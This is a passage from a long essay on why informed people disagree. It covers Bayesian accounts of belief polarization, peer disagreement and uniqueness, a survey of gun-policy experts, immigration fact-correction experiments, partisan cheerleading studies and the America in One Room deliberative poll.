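Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that the same evidence moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions exactly when one thinks the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true and the other thinks it is more likely if the hypothesis is false. If they agree on how likely the evidence is in each case, their beliefs must move in the same direction, whatever they believed beforehand.

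People can have different ratios even when they trust each other and the source. In an example from Jern and colleagues, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts, one who gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and one who gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The more pessimistic expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%. The other thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises the estimate to 67%.

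Asking who is playing white would easily end the chess disagreement. The ministry case is similar in principle. If records showed that the ministry publishes favourable evaluations for 60% of the policies that work and 30% of those that don't, Alice and Bob would both use a ratio of 2 and end at 67%. Their disagreement is about how the ministry behaves, which is a question of fact. But to compile those records, somebody has to decide which of the ministry's policies worked, and if Bob distrusts whoever does that, he and Alice would disagree again.

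### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became more convinced that it doesn't. Psychologists have often treated this as plain irrationality.

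Jern and colleagues show that ideal reasoners could do the same. In their model, Alice is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob is 20% sure that it deters crime but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that when the experts are right, 90% of studies reach the correct answer, and that when they are wrong, their biases leave each study with only a 50% chance of doing so.

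Two conflicting studies therefore suggest that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts probably doubt that the penalty deters, so her confidence that it does rises from 80% to 88%. Bob thinks they probably believe in deterrence, so his confidence falls from 20% to 12%.

Alice and Bob diverge only because neither of them knows what the experts think. If they learned that most experts believed in deterrence, the same two studies would lower both their probabilities, Alice's to 59% and Bob's to 8%. They would still be far apart, but closer than when they started.

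Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out. To see how often rational divergence occurs, they simulated three kinds of situation in which it is possible, choosing the probabilities at random. It occurred in between 5% and 12% of trials, so it was uncommon but not extremely rare.

People seem to diverge less than ideal reasoners would. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues, using 314 American adults. Participants had to diagnose a patient who had one of two types of disease, each with two variants. Half of them saw a chart showing that one type was more common, and the rest saw a chart showing the reverse. Everyone then learned the results of two conflicting tests. In the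 condition designed to polarize participants, an ideal reasoner who started out 65% confident that the patient had a given type should have risen to 83%, and one who started at 35% should have fallen to 17%.

About 45% of participants in that condition became surer of their first opinion, compared with 31% in a control group, but the average change in certainty was hardly different from the control group's. Evidence that should have made people less sure clearly did. The answers best fitted a model of someone who can keep only two possible diagnoses in mind at once. In a second study, with 1,206 people, telling some of them that one of the answers would raise their taxes had no clear effect on how they responded to the tests. The problems included acid lakes and a spreading disease, chosen because people were likely to care about them. Before seeing any test results, liberals and moderates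 leaned towards blaming human activity for the acidity, while conservatives didn't lean either way. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motives may affect the beliefs people bring to a problem more than how they read new evidence. Their results also suggest that limited brainpower doesn't always make polarization worse.

### Checking unwelcome evidence harder

The philosopher Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, looks at the death penalty case differently. People often accept a study that fits their view and search an opposing one for mistakes, and Kelly defends this as reasonable. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, contrasts this practice with dogmatism, in which a person simply dismisses the opposing study. Someone who scrutinizes the study at least reads it and may find a real flaw. Nobody has time to check everything, and a surprising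 result is more likely to contain a mistake than an expected one.

But if she looks for flaws on only one side, she will mostly find them there. Say there are ten studies of a gun law, five favourable and five unfavourable, each of which should double or halve a reader's odds. On each side, three of the five have a fatal flaw that only a careful reader will notice. Alice starts at 60%, checks only the unfavourable studies and throws out three of them. That leaves five studies in favour and two against, which takes her to 92%. Bob starts at 40%, does the reverse and ends at 8%, although neither of them has accepted a bad argument.

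If they show each other the flaws they found, both should throw out all six bad studies. The two good studies left on each side cancel out, so Alice and Bob go back to 60% and 40%. Full information undoes all the polarization here but leaves the original disagreement. It works this well because each has checked the studies that the other let through. If everyone had agreed with Alice, nobody would have found the flaws in the favourable studies.

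Alice should arguably adjust her opinion even before she talks to Bob. If she knows she checked only one side, she can guess that the side she didn't check has flaws too.

### When people can see their own polarization coming

None of these examples explains why people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion on one question in the philosophy of language, but most Oxford students took one side and most Harvard students took the other, so he could predict what he would come to think at each school. Standard Bayesian models don't allow this, because if Cohen could foresee that good evidence would make him more confident, he should already have been more confident.

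Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning a person can't tell exactly how she ought to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle in which some letters are missing and the question is whether any word fits. If she finds a word, she knows the puzzle has a solution, but if she doesn't, there may be no solution or she may have missed it.

Suppose half of such puzzles have a solution and she finds it in half of those. If she were a standard Bayesian, her confidence would drop from 50% to 33% whenever she found nothing, and the occasional jumps to 100% would exactly balance these drops. But if she isn't sure what her failure means, her confidence might reasonably drop only to, say, 45%. Her average confidence over many puzzles would then rise to about 59%, even though each search made her more accurate on average. Eventually she would become confident that more than half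 of the puzzles had solutions, which she had no reason to believe at the start.

Dorst argues that political arguments work like this too. A person's existing beliefs make it easier for her to spot flaws in arguments against her side, so looking for flaws tends to help her side more than it hurts it.

The disputed step is whether stopping at 45% is rational. Dorst answers that rational people can be unsure whether they have responded rationally, which standard models rule out. I think he's right about most real evidence, but the effect would shrink if people had better records of their own searches.

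Someone who learned that only a third of her unsolved puzzles had solutions would know to lower her confidence to 33% that such a puzzle has a solution. People rarely find out whether political arguments are sound, so being fully informed about them would require feedback on past judgments that hardly anyone has.

### Linked questions

Alice's and Bob's beliefs can also diverge when they interpret the evidence the same way. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that one piece of public evidence can push two people further apart on every question they disagree about, if it reveals how the questions are connected. The paper's example is about which economic and immigration policies are best, but the arithmetic is the same for two factual claims.

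Suppose Alice doubts two claims, that immigration lowers local wages and that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, while Bob leans towards believing both. Then a study convinces them that the two effects depend on the same feature of the labour market, so either both claims are true or neither is, but it provides no evidence about which.

| | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
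|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Only the wage claim true | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only the jobs claim true | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither claim true | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Alice's probability for each claim falls from 37.5% to 25%, and Bob's rises from 62.5% to 75%, so the gap between them doubles. Before the study, both put much of their probability on the mixed answers and agreed on how likely those were, but the study ruled them out.

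Direct evidence on either claim would help Alice and Bob agree. More information about the study's source or methods wouldn't, because they already agree about those. If a new study raised the odds of the wage claim tenfold, Alice would go to 77% and Bob to 97% on both claims. Danenberg proves that this kind of polarization can last only if the evidence never fully identifies the truth. With two yes-or-no questions, only the discovery that the answers go together can produce it permanently. It can't happen on a single question considered alone if both people agree on how the evidence bears on that question.

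### Rawls's burdens of judgement

Rawls's explanation of why reasonable people disagree is less mathematical. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed six burdens of judgement.

The evidence may be conflicting and complex, as it is in studies of child access laws. This is mainly a problem for factual claims.

Three of the burdens affect both facts and values. People may agree on which considerations matter and still weigh them differently, as when one reader thinks the fall in non-gun suicides invalidates the 13% estimate and another thinks it only weakens the estimate. Concepts are vague, so hard cases, such as what counts as a mass shooting, require judgement. And a person's whole life experience affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values. An emergency department nurse and a farmer who has kept a loaded rifle for forty years without an accident, for example, have very different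 experiences to draw on.

The last two burdens concern values. Questions often have different kinds of moral considerations on both sides, and these are hard to compare. No society can make room for every value, so every society has to choose among them.

Better information helps with some of these more than others. Defining "mass shooting" removes the vagueness, at least for one argument. More research can reduce conflicts in the evidence. Differences in life experience are harder to remove, because the nurse can describe what she has seen over twenty years but can't give others the same experience, and she may not know which parts of it formed her opinion.

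McMahon, in *Reasonable Disagreement*, calls a disagreement reasonable if it would survive open discussion among competent reasoners for as long as they cared to continue. He takes competent reasoners to be aware of all the relevant considerations, so his definition includes something close to full information. He accepts that good-faith discussion usually produces agreement by removing mistakes. He notes that a reasonable disagreement can end when new considerations turn up, so on factual questions such a disagreement may only mean that the decisive study doesn't exist yet.

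### Does the evidence support only one answer?

Suppose Alice and Bob have now resolved every disagreement they could with more information. They agree about the sources, the methods, the flaws and the definitions, but Alice still thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Could both be reasonable?

Defenders of "uniqueness" say no. They hold that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to any claim, so if two people with the same evidence disagree, at least one of them has misjudged it. The philosopher Roger White argued in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) that the alternative makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permitted both believing and disbelieving a claim, there would seem to be nothing wrong with taking a pill that gave you one belief or the other at random. Richard Feldman also defended uniqueness, using the example of a detective who has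 strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did. The detective should suspend judgement rather than pick one, and so should any colleague with the same evidence.

Permissivists think that the same evidence can support more than one attitude. Miriam Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) answers the worry that this makes beliefs arbitrary by pointing out that people have different standards for assessing evidence. One researcher might demand a lot of evidence before giving up a simple theory, while another gives it up sooner. Someone who trusts her own standards to lead her to the truth has a good reason not to take a pill that would give her a belief at random, even if she admits that other standards are reasonable.

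Feldman's detective example is convincing partly because the evidence is so evenly balanced. It is harder to believe that the studies of child access laws support a probability of exactly 71%, and that anyone who says 68% is mistaken. But it is also hard to believe the extreme form of permissivism, which says someone could read the same studies and reasonably arrive at 2%. The most plausible view is probably that the evidence allows a range of probabilities, which narrows as the evidence gets stronger. In that case, fully informed people would nearly agree on well-studied questions but might differ a lot on the many gun policies that researchers have barely examined.

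Full information does less to answer permissivism than to answer the other objections to the ideal-reasoner version, because permissivism is about people who already have the same information. Learning more about how a study was done won't settle how much evidence Alice should need before giving up a simple theory.

### What to do when an equal disagrees

If Alice respects Bob's judgement as much as her own, the fact that he disagrees may itself be evidence that she is wrong. Philosophers call two people "epistemic peers" if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill equally and work out the shares in their heads. Both are usually right, but this time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should remain confident, since each has as much reason to suspect their own arithmetic as the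 other's.

Christensen, Feldman and Hilary Kornblith apply the same reasoning to harder questions, as Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* explains. If an equally able person with the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion, that suggests your grounds are inadequate, and you should become less sure. Adam Elga defended a strong version of this view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), arguing that you can't treat the disagreement itself as a sign that you are the better judge. On this "equal weight" view, peers who are 60% and 40% confident in a claim should both move to about 50%.

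Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but two careless people arrive at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference puts them both at 80%, which is no more reasonable than what they thought before. Kelly thinks people should consider both the original evidence and the disagreement, so someone who assessed the evidence correctly may not have to move as far as someone who didn't. This is hard to apply because each person will think they are the one who assessed it correctly.

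Kelly had earlier defended a less conciliatory position in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), which starts with two disputes about the bombing of Japan in 1945, over how far Harry Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union and whether the bombing was morally justified. Kelly argued that knowing others disagree on such questions isn't in itself a good reason for doubt. He admitted to finding it unsettling that many people he respected rejected this view, but he didn't think that was a good reason to doubt it either.

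The debate is connected to uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence makes only one attitude reasonable. If uniqueness is true, a peer's disagreement shows that someone has made a mistake, possibly you. But if several attitudes are reasonable, two people can disagree without either having made a mistake, as Nielsen and Stewart point out, and it is less clear why Alice should change her mind.

Before Alice hears Bob's reasons, his opinion is a useful clue that she may have missed something. Once she is fully informed and has gone through every step of his argument, his opinion adds less, although she could still be misjudging the argument. A good judge's opinion keeps more of its value in a dispute over an analysis of suicide data than in one over the restaurant bill, because the friends can check the bill with a calculator and the analysis has no such simple check.

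If everyone followed the equal weight view, peers would converge almost automatically, even when the evidence was terrible. An outsider could learn little from their agreement unless they also reported their original opinions.

The view would have less effect in politics than it might seem to, because opponents seldom regard each other as peers. Elga argued that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, and each sees the other's answers as signs of poor judgement. The same is true of guns. If Alice and Bob each think the other is wrong about policing, self-defence and which researchers to trust, neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer on child access laws.

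## How much of a social dispute is about facts?

Smart and colleagues combined surveys from 2016 and 2020 to find out how much of the disagreement among gun-policy experts comes from different aims and how much from different beliefs about what the laws do. The 173 respondents included academics, policy commentators, congressional staff and people nominated by advocacy groups. "Expert" is a loose term for some of them, since more than a third described themselves as policy advocates.

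The survey covered 19 policies and ten outcomes. For eight of the outcomes, including gun suicides, gun homicides and participation in hunting, respondents estimated the percentage change a policy would cause in a typical state. For the other two, the right to bear arms and individuals' privacy, they picked a point on a scale from "major threat" to "major protection". They also rated each policy overall from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most people only some of the questions and filled in the missing answers statistically.

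### Two camps of experts

The experts fell into two camps based on their ratings, with hardly anyone in between. The 26 "permissive" experts mostly agreed with the National Rifle Association, and the 147 "restrictive" experts mostly agreed with gun-control groups such as the Brady Campaign. The sample wasn't representative, so these numbers don't show how common each view is. The table gives the median rating in each camp for some of the least and most disputed policies.

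| Policy | Permissive experts | Restrictive experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting people who try to buy guns when the law bars them from having one | 4 | 4 |
| Child access prevention law | 3 | 4 |
| Wider gun bans for people with mental illness | 3 | 4 |
| Stand-your-ground law | 4.5 | 1 |
| Recording and reporting gun sales | 1 | 5 |
| Licence to buy a gun or ammunition | 1 | 5 |
| Ban on selling "assault weapons" and high-capacity magazines | 1 | 5 |

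The camps agreed more about effects than these ratings suggest. The experts estimated the effects of 19 policies on ten outcomes, or 190 effects in all. For 46% of them, the two camps' median estimates went in the same direction or both showed no effect. For another 51%, one camp expected an effect and the other expected none. The camps expected opposite effects in only six cases, but some of those were important. For example, the median permissive expert estimated that stand-your-ground laws, which give more legal protection to people who use deadly force in public, would cut gun homicides by 5%, while the median restrictive expert estimated that they would raise them by 5%.

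More often, they disagreed about the size of an effect. The median restrictive expert thought a licence requirement would cut gun homicides by 10%. Permissive experts generally thought it would save no lives, and their median estimate was a 10% drop in hunting and sport shooting.

The camps disagreed especially about the effects of legally buying a handgun. The median permissive expert thought it lowers the owner's own risk of being murdered by 25%, while the median restrictive expert thought it raises that risk by 10%. For the owner's spouse or partner, the median permissive estimate was a 15% fall in risk and the median restrictive estimate was a 21% rise. These are factual claims, but researchers have trouble testing them because people who already face danger may be more likely to buy a gun.

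The experts also disagreed about how often people who can't use a gun will kill themselves another way. If a law prevented 100 gun suicides, the median permissive expert expected 50 more suicides by other means, and the median restrictive expert expected 4. So even if they agreed on how many gun suicides the law prevented, one would think it saved 50 lives and the other 96.

In 2016 the question was what share of the people a law stopped from shooting themselves would kill themselves another way, and the median answers were 90% and 20%. Both the sample and the wording had changed by 2020, so it's hard to say why the numbers fell so much. But the experts evidently didn't have very firm figures in mind.

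### Do the camps want different things?

Smart and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted an expert's rating of a policy from the effects that expert expected it to have. In one version, each outcome had the same weight for both camps, so expecting a given cut in gun homicides raised every expert's rating by the same amount. A second version let the weights differ between the camps. If restrictive experts cared mainly about deaths and permissive experts cared mainly about gun rights, the second version should have predicted the ratings much better.

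Giving each camp its own weights hardly improved the model, which explained 76% of the variation in ratings with shared weights and 77% with separate ones. In both camps, the expected effect on gun homicides mattered most, followed by the expected effect on gun suicides. Smart and colleagues conclude that the camps' opposing preferences come almost entirely from different expectations about effects.

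This probably overstates how factual the dispute is. Both camps expected taxes on guns and ammunition to have little or no effect on deaths and crime, yet the median permissive expert rated them 1 and the median restrictive expert rated them 4. They differed because permissive experts saw the taxes as a serious threat to the right to bear arms, while restrictive experts saw no threat. The model counts this as a difference in expected effects. But whether a tax threatens a right depends largely on what you think the right includes, which is a legal and moral question that studies of gun deaths can't answer.

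There were also some signs that the two camps had different aims. Permissive experts gave gun rights more weight than restrictive experts did. They supplied only 324 of the 2,339 ratings, so the shared weights mostly reflect the restrictive camp. When each camp could have its own weights, the model predicted 91% of permissive experts' ratings to within one point, up from 87% with shared weights. The method of filling in missing answers may also have hidden some of the difference, because it appears to have assumed that ratings and expected effects were related in the same way in both camps. Still, the result would have to be badly wrong for aims to matter more than expectations, at least when deaths are at stake.

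### Could the stated effects be rationalisations?

A more serious objection is that the experts may have decided which policies they liked first and then given estimates to match. Smart and colleagues accept that this would explain their results equally well.

Some of the answers look suspiciously convenient. The median restrictive expert thought that none of the 19 policies would affect the right to bear arms, though one banned the sale of certain guns. The median permissive expert thought that none would raise any kind of gun death by more than 2%, though the list included arming school staff and letting people carry guns without a permit. Most policies have costs, and people who see none in the policies they favour may not have looked carefully for them. But someone who sincerely believes that a policy has no costs will tend to favour it, so the same pattern would appear if the experts'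 beliefs about a policy's effects led them to support or oppose it.

Smart and colleagues argue that research would be useful in either case. If an expert secretly cares most about gun rights but argues that looser laws save lives, he evidently expects that argument to win. Good evidence that looser laws increase deaths would then take away his best public argument. This is a reasonable point about persuading the public, but it gives much less hope that the experts will agree with each other, because an expert who is rationalising can look for another argument when the first one fails.

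### What the gun research now supports

Stand-your-ground laws provide a partial test, because a fair amount of evidence about them already existed when the experts answered. Smart and colleagues cite six rigorous studies, all of which estimated that these laws increase gun homicides, with a median increase of 7%. The restrictive experts' estimate was close to this, while the permissive experts estimated a decrease. Some of the permissive experts may not have known the studies, or may have had objections to them, but the two groups clearly still disagreed despite the published evidence.

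For most of the other policies, there was little evidence to agree on. *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018), the first edition of RAND's evidence review, drew on 67 studies. By the time of RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), the reviewers had given their highest rating to two conclusions besides the one about child access laws. They concluded that gun violence is increased both by stand-your-ground laws and by "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria.

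The 2026 edition draws on about three times as many studies as the first. RAND is now more confident that requiring a permit to buy a gun, one of the most disputed policies in the survey, may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall. However, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the rating for this conclusion is only "limited", which is weaker than "moderate" or "supportive". A permissive expert who expects no effect from licensing should take this finding into account, but it doesn't establish the 10% cut that restrictive experts expected.

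Napoletano also reports major gaps in the research on defensive gun use, hunting and the gun industry. Permissive experts expected gun laws to do much of their harm in these areas. Someone who read every good study would therefore learn much more about the claimed benefits of gun laws than about the harms these experts expected. Until those gaps are filled, a permissive expert can accept all of RAND's findings and still reasonably say that the evidence on the laws' effects is incomplete.

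Others reject the findings outright. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, an article for the gun-rights group the Second Amendment Foundation, argues that the conclusions were predictable because the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold pay for the work. It's fair to ask who pays for research, but the Arnolds' money can't explain the first edition's conclusions. Their foundation began funding the project in June 2018, three months after that edition came out, and Williams considers that edition just as anti-gun as the later ones.

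### Correcting people about immigration

The gun survey could show only that beliefs and preferences are correlated. In an experiment, researchers can change a belief and then check whether the attitude changes with it. They have done this many times with beliefs about the size of the immigrant population, which Americans tend to overestimate.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information About Immigration* (2019), by the political scientists Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, reports seven survey experiments run over 11 years. The researchers told some participants how many immigrants there really were and compared them with participants who weren't told. Those who were told lowered their estimates, but their attitudes towards immigration barely changed, even when the researchers explicitly corrected their mistakes.

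Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate immigration because they dislike it, rather than the other way around, as is usually assumed. Someone who worries about immigration may notice it more and guess high when a pollster asks for a number. If so, correcting the guess would not reduce the worry.

The economists Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal had more success with a wider set of facts. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), they gave half of their American participants five statistics: the share of the population who are immigrants, the share who are in the country illegally, and immigrants' rates of unemployment, imprisonment and inability to speak English. The statistics made participants' attitudes towards immigrants more favourable, especially among Republicans and others who had started out more negative, and the change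 lasted at least a month. Their policy preferences changed less, although Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the extra statistics were closer to what people were worried about. Suppose a man opposes immigration because he thinks immigrants are unusually likely to commit crimes. Telling him that there are fewer immigrants than he thought doesn't address his reason, but telling him how often they go to prison does. His neighbour, who wants less immigration to preserve the national culture, could accept all five statistics without changing her view on immigration.

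The seven failed corrections show that this particular fact matters little to views on immigration, not that facts are irrelevant. Claims about what immigration causes may matter more, but they are much harder to establish. For example, researchers have disagreed, even with the same data, about whether immigration weakens public support for welfare programmes.

### Do people believe what they tell pollsters?

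Surveys may also exaggerate how much people disagree about facts. Supporters of the president's party usually say the economy is doing better than opponents say it is. Some may believe this, and others may say it only to support their side, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. One way to tell the difference is to pay people for correct answers, since cheerleading then costs them money.

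In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president, and paid some of them small amounts for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the two parties' answers by more than half. In one experiment, the researchers also paid some participants a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know, and this cut the gap by about 80%.

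Paying people for answering "don't know" matters because otherwise a person who has no idea loses nothing by guessing, and may well guess whatever suits her party. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats say unemployment rose under a Democratic president. An 80% cut would shrink that 30-point gap to six points. Much of the apparent disagreement would then have come from people on both sides who didn't know the answer.

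In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna likewise found that small payments made people's answers about the economy less partisan. They concluded that some partisans give the answer that flatters their party even when they know, or could work out, a less flattering one.

Paying people for correct answers isn't a perfect test of sincerity, though. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still give the official number to earn a dollar, which shrinks the partisan gap without changing his belief. A dollar may also be too little to make a loyal partisan say something embarrassing about her party, so some of the gap that remains may still be insincere.

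Later work has found more sincere disagreement. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid people for correct answers and let them look for information first. Partisan gaps persisted. Even with money at stake, people tended to choose sources friendly to their own side, and Peterson and Iyengar concluded that many sincerely held the resulting mistaken beliefs. Their searching is hard to explain as cheerleading, since someone who only wanted to cheer would have no need to look anything up.

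The two sets of results are compatible. If people know little about a question, payment will reveal their ignorance, but if they then look for answers in sources they already trust, they can end up with real, opposing beliefs. This weakens the case that information would bring people together, because disagreement can persist even when people have both a motive to be accurate and an opportunity to learn.

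These experiments also work only for questions with a known answer. Nobody could have paid the gun experts for correctly stating how much a licence law reduces homicides, because nobody knows. A researcher could instead pay them for correctly predicting the result of the next good study. If payment moved the permissive experts' predictions towards those of the restrictive experts, that would suggest that some of the permissive experts' stated estimates were rationalisations.

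### Policies that most people agree on

Experts and activists can also make the public look more divided than it is. The median permissive expert gave gun licensing the worst possible rating, and the median restrictive expert gave it the best. But in polls from 2019 that Smart and colleagues cite, between 72% and 77% of American adults favoured requiring a licence to buy a gun, almost certainly including many Republicans. The public was more evenly split on banning assault weapons, with 47% to 64% in favour.

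Guns aren't unusual in this respect. PBS News' *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'* (2026) reported data showing that Americans agree on many difficult topics, across more than 100 policies. Findings from two researchers featured on the programme suggest that the country is divided more over politics than policy. People can vote for opposing parties, and dislike each other for it, while wanting many of the same laws.

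Agreement on a policy suggests that the best-known disputes are a poor sample of the questions on which people might disagree, though people who agree on a policy may still disagree on the facts. Candidates have little to fight about when both parties' voters like a policy, so people hear less about it.

*Is America really that polarized?* (NPR, 2026) draws on research showing that people also overestimate how different their views are, and it describes a "messy middle" majority with overlapping opinions. One interviewee, Shanna Berry, is an Air Force veteran who has supported President Trump. Asked about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, she said ending the regime was necessary, but she wasn't sure the operation was legal and suspected oil was a large part of the motive. Many of Trump's opponents would share those doubts. But Berry and her friend Alma Ong stay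 friends partly by not talking about politics, which gives them few chances to find out where they agree.

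## What happens when citizens are informed and deliberate?

Friends who avoid discussing politics, like Berry and Ong, never find out whether a proper conversation would bring their views closer. Political scientists have studied this by giving ordinary people balanced information and time to discuss it. Their experiments are the most direct test of the good-conditions version of the thesis.

### Simulating an informed public

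The cheapest method is to use an ordinary survey to estimate how respondents would have answered if they had known more, without actually informing them. The survey has to record each person's opinion, social characteristics (such as age, sex, income and religion) and political knowledge.

The researcher first estimates how opinions vary with these characteristics among people who know little and among people who know a lot. She then gives everyone the highest knowledge score, keeps their other characteristics the same, and predicts their opinions. Roughly speaking, she assigns a poorly informed Catholic woman of 60 the opinion predicted for a well-informed Catholic woman of 60.

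In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how fully informed people would have voted in six American presidential elections. On average, a voter's estimated chance of backing a given candidate was about 10 percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out, but he estimated that incumbents still did about five points better, and Democrats about two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. A change of that size can decide an election, but it leaves the electorate almost as divided as before. Scott Althaus applied the method to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). The simulated informed public often held noticeably different views from the real one, but its social groups still disagreed.

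Information can even widen a gap in these simulations. Suppose that among people who know little about politics, half of tenants and half of landlords support rent control, because many of them are guessing. Suppose also that 70% of well-informed tenants and 20% of well-informed landlords support it. The simulation would then put the two groups 50 points apart, though they might agree completely about what rent control does and want different things.

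The method's main weakness is that well-informed people differ from others in ways that surveys don't measure. A woman whose parents were activists may have learned both her facts and her opinions from them, but the simulation would count her opinions as an effect of knowing the facts. The measures of knowledge are also crude. Bartels used interviewers' impressions of how informed people were, and Althaus used quizzes about politics. Someone can know which party controls the Senate without having seen any research on gun laws.

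### America in One Room

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced briefings, talk in moderated groups and question experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the voters from a nationally representative panel, along with a control group of 844 who answered the same questions without the briefings or discussions.

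The briefings gave the best evidence-based arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the briefings, which left out which party or candidate favoured a proposal. This may matter, because in another experiment just showing people party logos interfered with what they learned from each other.

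Participants were randomly assigned to groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own views. Each group agreed on questions for panels of opposing experts and could also send queries to neutral fact-checkers. There were no votes or shows of hands. Everyone rated the proposals privately, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), before the event and again at the end.

Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties. On each one, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its most extreme members. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one on a Pacific trade agreement that both parties ended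 up supporting.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 | 2.92 | 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
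| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 | 6.49 | 4.61 | 4.58 | 1.74 | 1.91 |

In the first four rows, both parties moved in the same direction, one further than the other, rather than toward each other. For instance, the share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the share of Democrats who opposed the idea rose from 58% to 75%. This is roughly what one would expect if both parties drew similar lessons from the same arguments. On the minimum wage, Democrats seem to have responded to the argument that a single national figure doesn't account for differences between local economies.

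The same pattern could also appear if the briefings or the experts favoured one side. A consistent partisan slant seems unlikely, because participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics. But each topic could have had its own slant, and a committee's approval doesn't entirely rule that out.

The gap between the parties widened slightly on capital gains tax, on expanding oil and gas production and on the Green New Deal, a plan for major public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. Even where the parties moved closer, they often remained far apart. For example, on the Paris climate agreement, the gap shrank from 5.2 points to 4.5.

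The choice of proposals also makes deliberation look more unifying than it was. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals. People who give extreme answers in one survey also tend to give milder ones in the next, even if nothing has happened in between. The study's control group helps correct for this, and 20 of the 26 changes were still significant when compared with the control group.

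The participants learned some facts about the issues, but the main results are about which policies they favoured. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) also found a delayed gain in more general political knowledge. Right after the weekend, participants were no better at saying which party controlled the House and the Senate, but ten months later they were better, apparently because they had started paying more attention to politics.

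Ten months after a weekend of deliberation, participants' policy views had mostly gone back to where they started. Fishkin and colleagues scored each person's views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose back to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, there seems to be no lasting effect on policy views. After the weekend, Democrats and Republicans also rated each other 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, but PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that these feelings mostly reverted too.

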